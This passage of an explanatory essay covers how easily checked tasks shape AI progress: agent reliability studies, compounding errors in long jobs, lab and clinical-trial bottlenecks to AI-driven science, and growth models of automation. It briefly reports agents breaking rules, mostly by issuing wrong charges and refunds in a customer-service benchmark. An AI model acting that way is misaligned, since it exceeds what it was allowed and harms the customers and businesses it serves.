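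The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, points out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. A scientific hypothesis is the other way round, since anyone can propose one but testing it may take years. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese summary of Wei's post, gives the law as follows: the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Checking is easy when

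- answers are objectively right or wrong
- a check takes seconds
- many answers can go through the check at once
- the result closely tracks real quality
- the score can rank answers, instead of only passing or failing them.

Coding tasks with good tests meet most of these conditions, but advising on a company merger meets almost none, because the results take years to appear and depend on many things besides the advice.

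Preparing checks by hand takes a lot of work, but *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a way to automate it for agents that operate a computer. Each practice task comes with a program that has to reject the computer's starting state and accept a correctly finished one. A program that looked only for a file with the right name would meet both conditions but would also accept an empty file, so a further stage tests whether each program matches the task's instruction and repairs those that don't.

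AI models fail at some work that is easy to check, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain all their weaknesses. OpenAI's agents fail most of the complex coding tasks they get for inference software, although coding is one of the easiest kinds of work to test. AI models also make mistakes about pictures even when the right answer is clear.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. The exam includes an original only if at least three of the four people who tried it got it right. It also includes only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models got wrong. The exam is therefore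 good at finding blind spots, but it doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use.

The best five models got 96 to 98 per cent of the questions right on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row, they averaged 86 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92 per cent.

If errors were random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The real figures are higher because each model's errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Trying again can help only with the rest, which came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others.

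There is no equivalent figure for people, because each person tried each question only once. They got 91 per cent of the original questions right without calculators or other tools.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The models misjudged positions and directions, or miscounted objects, often by one. Longer reasoning helped little on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its 16-in-a-row score fell from 98 to 55 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 70 to 67 per cent on visual ones. People found the visual questions easiest and did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test of visual questions that people can answer, found a similar weakness. The best of eight models answered only 66 per cent correctly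 within three tries.

### Reliability in agents

Inconsistency matters more when an AI system takes actions than when it only answers questions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four properties, which they measure in twelve ways. Two of them, Kapoor and Narayanan, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

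| Property | What the measures cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts | Low, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Good with faults and new formats; rewording still trips up many models |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | The match has improved; the separation has not on open-ended tasks |
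| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the results are | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common problem |

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One had 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the other had 26 airline customer-service tasks. Agents attempted every task five times under the same conditions. They also attempted five reworded versions of each task, and did runs in which tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

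The main measure of consistency uses p, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Suppose two agents each succeed 60 per cent of the time. One always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other has a 60 per cent chance on every task, so it scores 0.04. An employer can give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but has to check everything the second one produces.

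Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability (which excludes safety) across models released over 24 months, although accuracy rose a lot. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and close to zero on general tasks. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

Part of this result comes from how the consistency formula works. An agent that never solves a task scores 1, while one that solves it half the time scores 0 despite being more useful. A model that is gaining new abilities can therefore look less consistent until it masters them. The study also covers only two benchmarks, and companies have released several generations of models since the newest ones it tested.

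A common objection is that agents will become reliable anyway as models improve, since an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that people keep giving them harder ones.

### A hundred steps at 99 per cent

Small error rates matter a great deal in long jobs. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, then

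chance of finishing n steps correctly = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 steps right in a row. The next table shows what happens if the agent checks each step and retries once when the check finds a mistake.

| Checking | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Finds half of the mistakes | 99.5% | 60% |
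| Finds nine in ten | 99.89% | 90% |
| Finds all of them | 99.99% | 99% |
| Finds all of them, but half recur on the retry | 99.5% | 60% |

The last row is the most worrying for today's agents, because even a perfect check can't get an agent past a step it always gets wrong. The agent would need a different method, a different model or a person's help.

When only the finished job can be checked, the agent can repeat all 100 steps until the result passes, which takes 2.7 attempts on average. With a check at every step, it has to repeat only about one step in a hundred. If even the final result is hard to judge, retrying doesn't help, because nobody knows which attempt to keep.

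AI therefore has an advantage both in training and in use when its work is easy to check. A coding agent learns from tests and can run more tests to catch its own mistakes. An agent that gives strategic advice can do neither, so the gap between the two kinds of work is wider than training alone would make it.

A modest improvement in an agent's reliability at each step can greatly increase the length of task it can complete. If mistakes fall from 1 per cent of steps to 0.1 per cent, the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent, and the agent can do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success as before. Poor reliability on long jobs today is therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit.

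Real agents can also recover from many of their mistakes. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticise most of Google's evidence for that claim, but say it adds to the signs that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods "without getting stuck or confused".

### Faster AI research without broader ability

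The work that speeds up AI research may be the kind that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide AI ability into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which affect what the economy produces. Better algorithms can raise both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms doesn't include broad capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at improving AI while making little progress at tasks such as managing a building site.

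Whether broad capabilities speed up too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms. If algorithms start to improve twice as fast, but each improvement adds only half as much to broad capabilities as before, those capabilities grow no faster. This could happen if AI already has what it needs to surpass people at improving algorithms, while a lack of data holds back its other abilities.

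Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to reach beyond AI research to other work that is easy to check. Old mathematical puzzles might be solved and computational chemistry might produce new materials, while progress in messier fields remains slow. They call the clean split between the two kinds of capability a strong simplification.

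Uneven ability could also interrupt the acceleration of AI research. In their model, a growth spurt starts when AI improves one part of training and ends when another part limits progress. They suggest that AI will help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making finished models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. A company judging whether a spurt will last should therefore check whether AI has begun to improve the parts that are expensive to test.

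### Practice and the outside world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) similarly argues that a datacentre of automated AI researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would raise its test scores without learning to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company, because it would have little chance to practise such tasks. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

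The argument starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. The internet contains actual code, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares training on these to learning chess from commentary instead of from games. Learning more from each example would not help a system that had no examples of the work.

Simulated practice might fill the gap, but Reed doubts that AI researchers could tell whether a simulation was teaching the right thing. Even in coding, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that pass one well-known benchmark's automatic graders. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows what customers will choose until they do.

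If this is right, AI will become good at most jobs only as fast as people let it try them. That is slower than improving algorithms, but AI companies' customers already use AI for real work. How much the companies learn from this depends partly on what their customers agree to share.

The argument is weakest on learning itself. People can learn an unfamiliar job while doing it, so an AI that learned equally well wouldn't need to practise every job in advance. Reed replies that nobody could design such a system without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But mathematics, coding and games already provide very varied problems, and a method that learned quickly in all of them might work elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a narrow system working to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from few examples and keep learning while in use, which could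 quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

### How quickly weak spots close

Some weaknesses have shrunk very fast. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 16 correct answers in a row for 50 per cent of the question groups, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 74 per cent. On visual questions, the score doubled from 31 to 62 per cent. Kelly and colleagues tested both models before releasing any of the questions, so the newer model can't have learned the answers from the published exam. Research judgment has also improved quickly, as the TasteVal results showed.

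Scores like these don't show whether a company fixed each weakness separately or whether the model got better at everything. The difference affects how fast the remaining weaknesses will disappear. Reed thinks companies mostly fix them one at a time, and cites a description by Mechanize, which builds training tasks, of an engineer spending a week on a task that addresses a single failure.

This work is highly parallel, so if AI agents could do the engineer's job, a thousand of them could address a thousand failures in the same week. An AI that excelled at AI research could in this way remove many of its own weaknesses, including those that matter only outside AI research. The method in *UI-Mate* is an early example for computer use. It works because a program can check whether an agent has finished a task. Nobody has shown how to build a similar check for whether a business strategy is good.

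### Do skills carry over?

If training on checkable tasks also improved other work, companies would not need a check for every kind of work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this with small open models in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of one model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and how answers were scored. Some copies worked on mathematics problems, and a program checked their final answers. Others answered open-ended chat requests, and a reward model (a second AI model that has learned which answers people prefer) scored them.

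| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 59% | 27% |
| Mathematics, with a program checking answers | 80% | 83% | 64% |
| Chat, with a reward model scoring answers | 79% | 82% | 79% |

The last column shows how often another AI model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an early version of GPT-4. Training on mathematics alone raised this figure by 38 percentage points, while training on chat raised it by 53. This suggests that some skill carries over from work that can be checked to work that is a matter of judgment.

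Training on more questions with automatically checkable answers didn't close the remaining gap. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many such questions, from many subjects, reached only 65 per cent on the open-ended requests. Skills carried over better from chat to mathematics and coding, where the chat-trained model nearly matched the mathematics-trained one and fell behind mainly on the hardest competition problems.

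This result is evidence against the idea that models improve only at the tasks they are trained on, but it doesn't show that companies can do without human judgment. The reward model was trained on a large collection of human preferences, which is practical to gather for chat answers because people can compare two in a minute or so. Judgments on research programmes or company strategies would be much harder to collect, because the quality of such work may take years to show. Yin and colleagues didn't test work of that kind.

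## Research that depends on the physical world

A computer can check a proof or a program, but most sciences also need experiments or observations in the physical world. An AI system can propose a new drug in seconds, but doctors then have to give it to patients and wait to see what it does.

Amodei thinks people should ask how much being smarter would help with each task, and how soon. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", by analogy with the marginal return to labour, the extra output a business gets from one more worker. The returns are high in chess, where a slightly better player wins more games, and low for a gardener waiting for tomatoes to ripen.

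### Five limits on intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, because some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead
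- constraints from people, including laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information.

Chaos severely limits forecasting because small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring today's conditions a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

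Physical laws are permanent, but Amodei expects AI to eventually find ways around many of the other limits. For example, it might help build a bigger particle accelerator or find experiments on cells that can replace experiments on animals. He therefore expects these other limits to matter most in the early years.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He bases this on the view that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

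One of his reasons is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small, and few people believed in them. Most didn't depend on one another, so AI copies could work on many at once.

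This evidence is weaker than it looks. People remember the small, neglected projects that succeeded and forget the ones that failed. Biologists also spent much of those 25 years working out what CRISPR does in bacteria, which took experiments as well as imagination.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. These views are consistent because running more projects at once is easier than shortening each one. Suppose a treatment needs four rounds of experiments, each lasting a year and planned from the results of the last. No number of AI copies can finish it in less than four years, but a thousand such projects could finish in the same four years if there were enough laboratories and patients.

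Amodei also thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. Small benefits are hard to detect, and a drug with half the effect needs about four times as many patients for the same certainty. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he argues that two months would have been enough. But the vaccines were an unusually favourable case, because COVID was so common that the trials could quickly compare infections in the vaccine and placebo groups, and because governments paid for factories before the results were in.

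### Benjamin Jones's model

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a formula. (The model of research effort and harder ideas came from a different economist, Charles Jones.) It treats research as a large number of tasks, each of which people or machines can do:

rate of progress = constant × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

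Here r is the output of one task, and Z is the current level of whatever the researchers want to improve, such as survival after a heart attack. The exponent φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises. The most important number is θ, which plays the same role as ρ in the formula for computing power and research labour. It is negative in the model, so slow tasks hold back the rest.

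If θ is −1, the formula uses a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values. In that case, if one of two equally important tasks becomes a thousand times more productive, the whole project moves only about twice as fast.

Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated θ in hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1. They measured how different people's contributions combine, and those of machines might combine differently. Jones also notes that his computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as much.

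His main example is a laboratory that spends two-thirds of its budget on people and one-third on machines. The middle column of the table shows how much faster the laboratory could work if every machine became infinitely productive and took over some of the human tasks. The last column extends the example to a case where half of the original machine spending goes on things AI can't improve, such as microscopes and buildings.

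| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up, all machines infinitely productive | Maximum speed-up, half of the original machines unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| All | No limit | 36 times |

The 2.25 in the first row is 1.5 × 1.5. Progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5 because the machine tasks no longer slow it down, and by another factor of 1.5 because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks.

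The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters much more than how well it does them. With θ at −1, even infinitely good machines can't make research ten times as fast until they take over about half of the human tasks. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not make research ten times as fast in a field where most human tasks can't be done on a computer.

The model measures how much progress a budget buys, not how long the first result takes. Extra money can pay for more clinical trials at once, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow each patient for a year. The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out the possibility that AI could invent a method that makes a slow task unnecessary.

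### Three stages of a new drug

Drug development is a simple example of research that involves waiting. The first stage, finding a target in the body and designing a molecule to act on it, usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. Trials follow, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical durations from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. Phase 1 tests safety and takes several months, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works and takes up to two years, and phase 3 compares the drug with the alternatives and takes one to four years.

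The table uses stage lengths within those ranges. It leaves out animal safety tests, the FDA's review and any gaps between stages, so real drugs take longer.

| Case | Discovery and design | Phases 1 and 2 | Phase 3 | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 years | 2 years | 3 years | 9 years | |
| Thinking takes no time | 0 | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 1.8 times |
| Thinking takes no time, trials take half as long | 0 | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 times |

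Even the second row is too favorable to AI, because part of discovery is physical work. Chemists have to make the molecules and test them on cells and animals.

The failure rate of drug trials matters as much as their length. According to FDA figures, about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder pass phase 3. Six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials therefore succeed. If AI chose drugs well enough to double the success rate in phase 2, about 13 would succeed, even if every trial took as long as it does now.

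### Where nobody has to wait

Jones expects the largest gains in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design. The results of 2026, including the Navier–Stokes proof, fit this well.

In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version followed the next day. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. This conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent of a matrix is far harder to calculate than the determinant, a closely related quantity.

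In cryptography, Anthropic reported in July that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, after experts had reviewed the design for two years. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

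Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval* (2026). The model got 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations right, for less than $3 each on average. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day.

In physics, these gains stop when a theory has to be tested, because researchers can calculate what a theory predicts but not whether it is true. At $3 each, a thousand calculations of this kind would cost $3,000, but particle physicists would still need an accelerator to find out which predictions were right.

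### AI-designed drugs in 2026

As of October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The table lists three of the most advanced candidates.

| Drug and company | Condition | What AI did | Stage | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
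| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Optimised an antibody | Phase 3 | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 | Main results around October 2029 |

Rentosertib, Insilico's fibrosis drug, is the clearest case of AI speeding up discovery. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico went from finding the target to choosing a molecule in about 18 months. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo.

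The first patient in the phase 3 trial received the drug in September 2026. The trial will take about three years, twice as long as the discovery, though each of the 320 or so patients takes the drug or a placebo for only one year. Recruiting patients and collecting and analysing results presumably take up most of the other two years, and better organisation could shorten this work.

The psoriasis drug zasocitinib is a good test of Amodei's claim that drugs move quickly through trials when they work well. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and that the drug beat both placebo and an existing pill. The FDA gave it a priority review, with a decision due in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But researchers identified the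 compound in 2020, so the process will have taken six or seven years, compared with Amodei's figure of about one year, even though the drug's effect is large and shows within weeks.

Zasocitinib is also weak evidence about AI. Its discoverers at the company Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation and aimed at an already known target. Nimbus's head of research has rejected the label "first AI-approved drug".

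AI-designed drugs seem to do well in phase 1 trials. Dubach, in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, cites a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues in which at least 80 per cent of these drugs succeeded, compared with the FDA's usual 70 per cent. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the advantage may not last in later trials. This would make sense, because a well-designed molecule can be safe and easy to absorb but still act on something that doesn't cause the disease.

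There is too little data to tell whether AI makes drugs more likely to pass phase 2 trials. IntuitionLabs reports that 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2. If AI made no difference and a third of drugs passed phase 2, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least four of those eight would pass.

Santoro (2026) argues on the site ProMarket that AI has transformed the search for molecules, which was never the costly part of drug development or the part where most drugs fail. This is a strong objection to forecasts based on faster design, but a weaker one to forecasts based on AI choosing better targets, which could prevent some of the failures. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, will help to test this because AI picked its target, which nobody had linked to the condition before. Verge Genomics' AI-identified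 drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in an early trial.

### Automated laboratories and robots

Amodei's forecast assumes that AI will go well beyond speeding up design and act as a virtual biologist that plans experiments and has laboratory robots or human assistants carry them out. A robot that works all 168 hours of the week can handle about four times as many samples as a technician who works 40 hours at the same speed.

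Automating lab work increases the number of experiments more than it shortens each one. If an experiment needs a day of handling and two weeks for cells to grow, instant handling cuts it from 15 days to 14. The gain is larger in fields with more ideas than people to test them. Materials science may be one, since Jones notes that AI tools such as GNoME can already identify new materials that people might find hard or costly to discover, but someone still has to make and measure each one.

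In Jones's model, the largest gains come from increasing the share of human tasks that machines can do, and better robots would increase that share. Amodei suggested in January 2026 that AI could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots itself. The fleet would need factories and parts, so it would take longer to expand than a workforce of AI copies, which needs only chips.

### How far the slow stages could shrink

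Simulation could replace some experiments. The best example so far is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists previously had to measure. Amodei treats it as a proof of principle for AI in biology. Jones cites it as a huge gain at one task that has not made drug development much faster overall. Both are right, but to replace clinical trials, a simulation would have to predict what a drug does in the whole human body, and researchers would need trials to show that its predictions were reliable.

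If better selection meant that every drug entering phase 3 passed, the same number of phase 3 trials would produce nearly four times as many successful drugs, still well short of Amodei's factor of ten. Closing the gap would require more trials or smaller ones. If the drugs also worked twice as well, each trial would need only about a quarter as many patients, so in theory the same number of patients would be enough to test about 14 times as many successful drugs.

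Safety testing still limits how small a trial can be, however well the drug works. A trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Regulators could accept less certainty about rare harms, or watch for them after approval, but greater intelligence cannot make a small trial as informative about those harms as a large one.

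Running trials in parallel also requires patients. Generate's two asthma trials need 1,572 people in total. The first participant received the drug in January 2026, and the company expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028. Asthma is common, so AI might find volunteers much faster by searching medical records. For a rare disease, though, trials of a hundred promising drugs would compete for the same few patients.

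Some people think this underestimates what a much smarter AI could do. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei's essay says AI will probably keep improving, but that each gain in intelligence will help science less. A far more intelligent system might well need only one experiment where people need ten, but it would still have to run that one unless it could predict the result, and some results take years to appear.

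Ageing is the extreme case because it can take decades to see whether a treatment extends life. Amodei thinks AI could double the human lifespan within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years, but notes that people might not know by then whether it had. He hopes for a reliable biological measure of ageing that would give answers sooner. To be sure that such a measure predicted lifespan, researchers would have to compare it with how long people lived.

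## How much faster the economy could grow

Bottlenecks like those that slow drug trials exist throughout the economy. US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for decades. Forecasts of AI's effect on that rate range from almost no change to an economy that doubles every year. Most economists who make these forecasts treat production as a list of tasks. They estimate which tasks machines will take over and how well machines will do them, then calculate the effect on total output.

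### Weak links

Economists call tasks that act as bottlenecks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. If a machine did a restaurant's washing-up instantly, customers would still wait for the cook.

The arithmetic uses the same CES formula that gives a ceiling when researchers run short of chips, with tasks as the inputs. If tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of one-half, output is the harmonic mean of their productivities:

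output = 1 ÷ average of (1 ÷ productivity of each task)

Suppose every task starts with a productivity of 1. If half of the tasks become infinitely productive, the average of the reciprocals of productivity falls to one-half, so output only doubles. If 90 per cent become infinitely productive, that average falls to one-tenth and output rises tenfold.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general version:

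output compared with before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here, s is the automated tasks' share of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula to different values of s and σ.

| Share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
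| One-third (all thinking work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive AI in every job people can do at a computer would make the economy less than a fifth larger.

These gains assume that people whose tasks are automated do no other work afterwards. If all the freed workers and equipment could move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, automating half of the economy at a σ of 0.5 would multiply output by four instead of two, and automating 90 per cent would multiply it by 100. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, so the real gain would probably fall between these two extremes.

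### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when it was written. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they used to, and their wages have risen. Musicians' wages have to rise too, or people would stop becoming musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with factory goods. Because of this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of what people spend.

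Suppose an economy splits its spending equally between two sectors and σ is 0.5. If one sector becomes 100 times as productive, total output nearly doubles, but that sector's share of spending falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Doubling that sector's output from there would add only about 0.5 per cent to GDP.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, machines gradually take over tasks from people. Each newly automated task increases the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, but the falling price of what machines make reduces it. These two effects can roughly cancel out, so growth can stay steady for a long time while machines take over almost all tasks. This would help explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth accelerate sharply. The model allows explosive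 growth if AI takes over every task, both in producing goods and in finding new ideas.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large gains will come only after machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

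The comparison with computers is good evidence that making a few tasks enormously cheaper does little for growth. It is weaker evidence about a technology that can take over many new tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's reconstruction of past growth suggests that most of the gains come from automating new tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but existing machines had kept improving, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

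Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same kinds of task. To estimate this, they needed to know which tasks businesses had automated and when, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Its answers put the automated share of tasks at 33 per cent in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

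### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have in American business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant.

In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks always need them, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

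The weak-link model can therefore produce very fast growth, although people usually cite it against that possibility. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports 13 per cent growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but expects at least 30 per cent by then because automation may come earlier than Jones is willing to assume.

### Acemoglu's small number

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For small changes, a simple formula is enough:

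productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI changes × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of work tasks. He assumed firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early experiments with AI writing and customer-service tools suggested an average cost saving of about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year.

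All three inputs now look too low. The 20 per cent figure came from a study of what GPT-4-era models could do, and the savings estimate came from tools that helped people for a few minutes at a time. AI agents now complete some jobs that would take a person hours or days. The 23 per cent figure came from a study of whether computer vision was worth its cost, and the price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen several-fold each year. The formula also leaves out new products and faster research.

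Doubling all three inputs would multiply the result by eight, to about half a percentage point a year. That is at the bottom of the range of 0.5 to 1.3 points that Aghion and Simon Bunel reached in 2024, as reported by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu with different inputs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Better AI has made Acemoglu's number out of date, but even the top of Aghion and Bunel's range would leave American growth below 4 per cent.

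### Workers that an economy can build

The case for explosive growth, meaning growth about ten times as fast as today's, is that AI could keep a shortage of workers from limiting the economy. A richer country can build more factories, but it can't produce more adults to work in them the same way, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less than the last. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI could remove this limit. If AI can do people's work, an economy can use its output to buy more AI workers, which produce more output. More workers can also come up with more ideas, as happened for much of history when better farming fed a larger population.

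According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. They also say regulation, physical limits and failures to control AI could prevent it. Erdil's forecast that AI won't do all remote work until the 2040s is compatible with this, since growth could speed up late and still become explosive.

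Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a review of economic models. Fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly increase growth in nearly all the models, but automating research alone might not.

If machines did all the work, growth would follow a simple formula:

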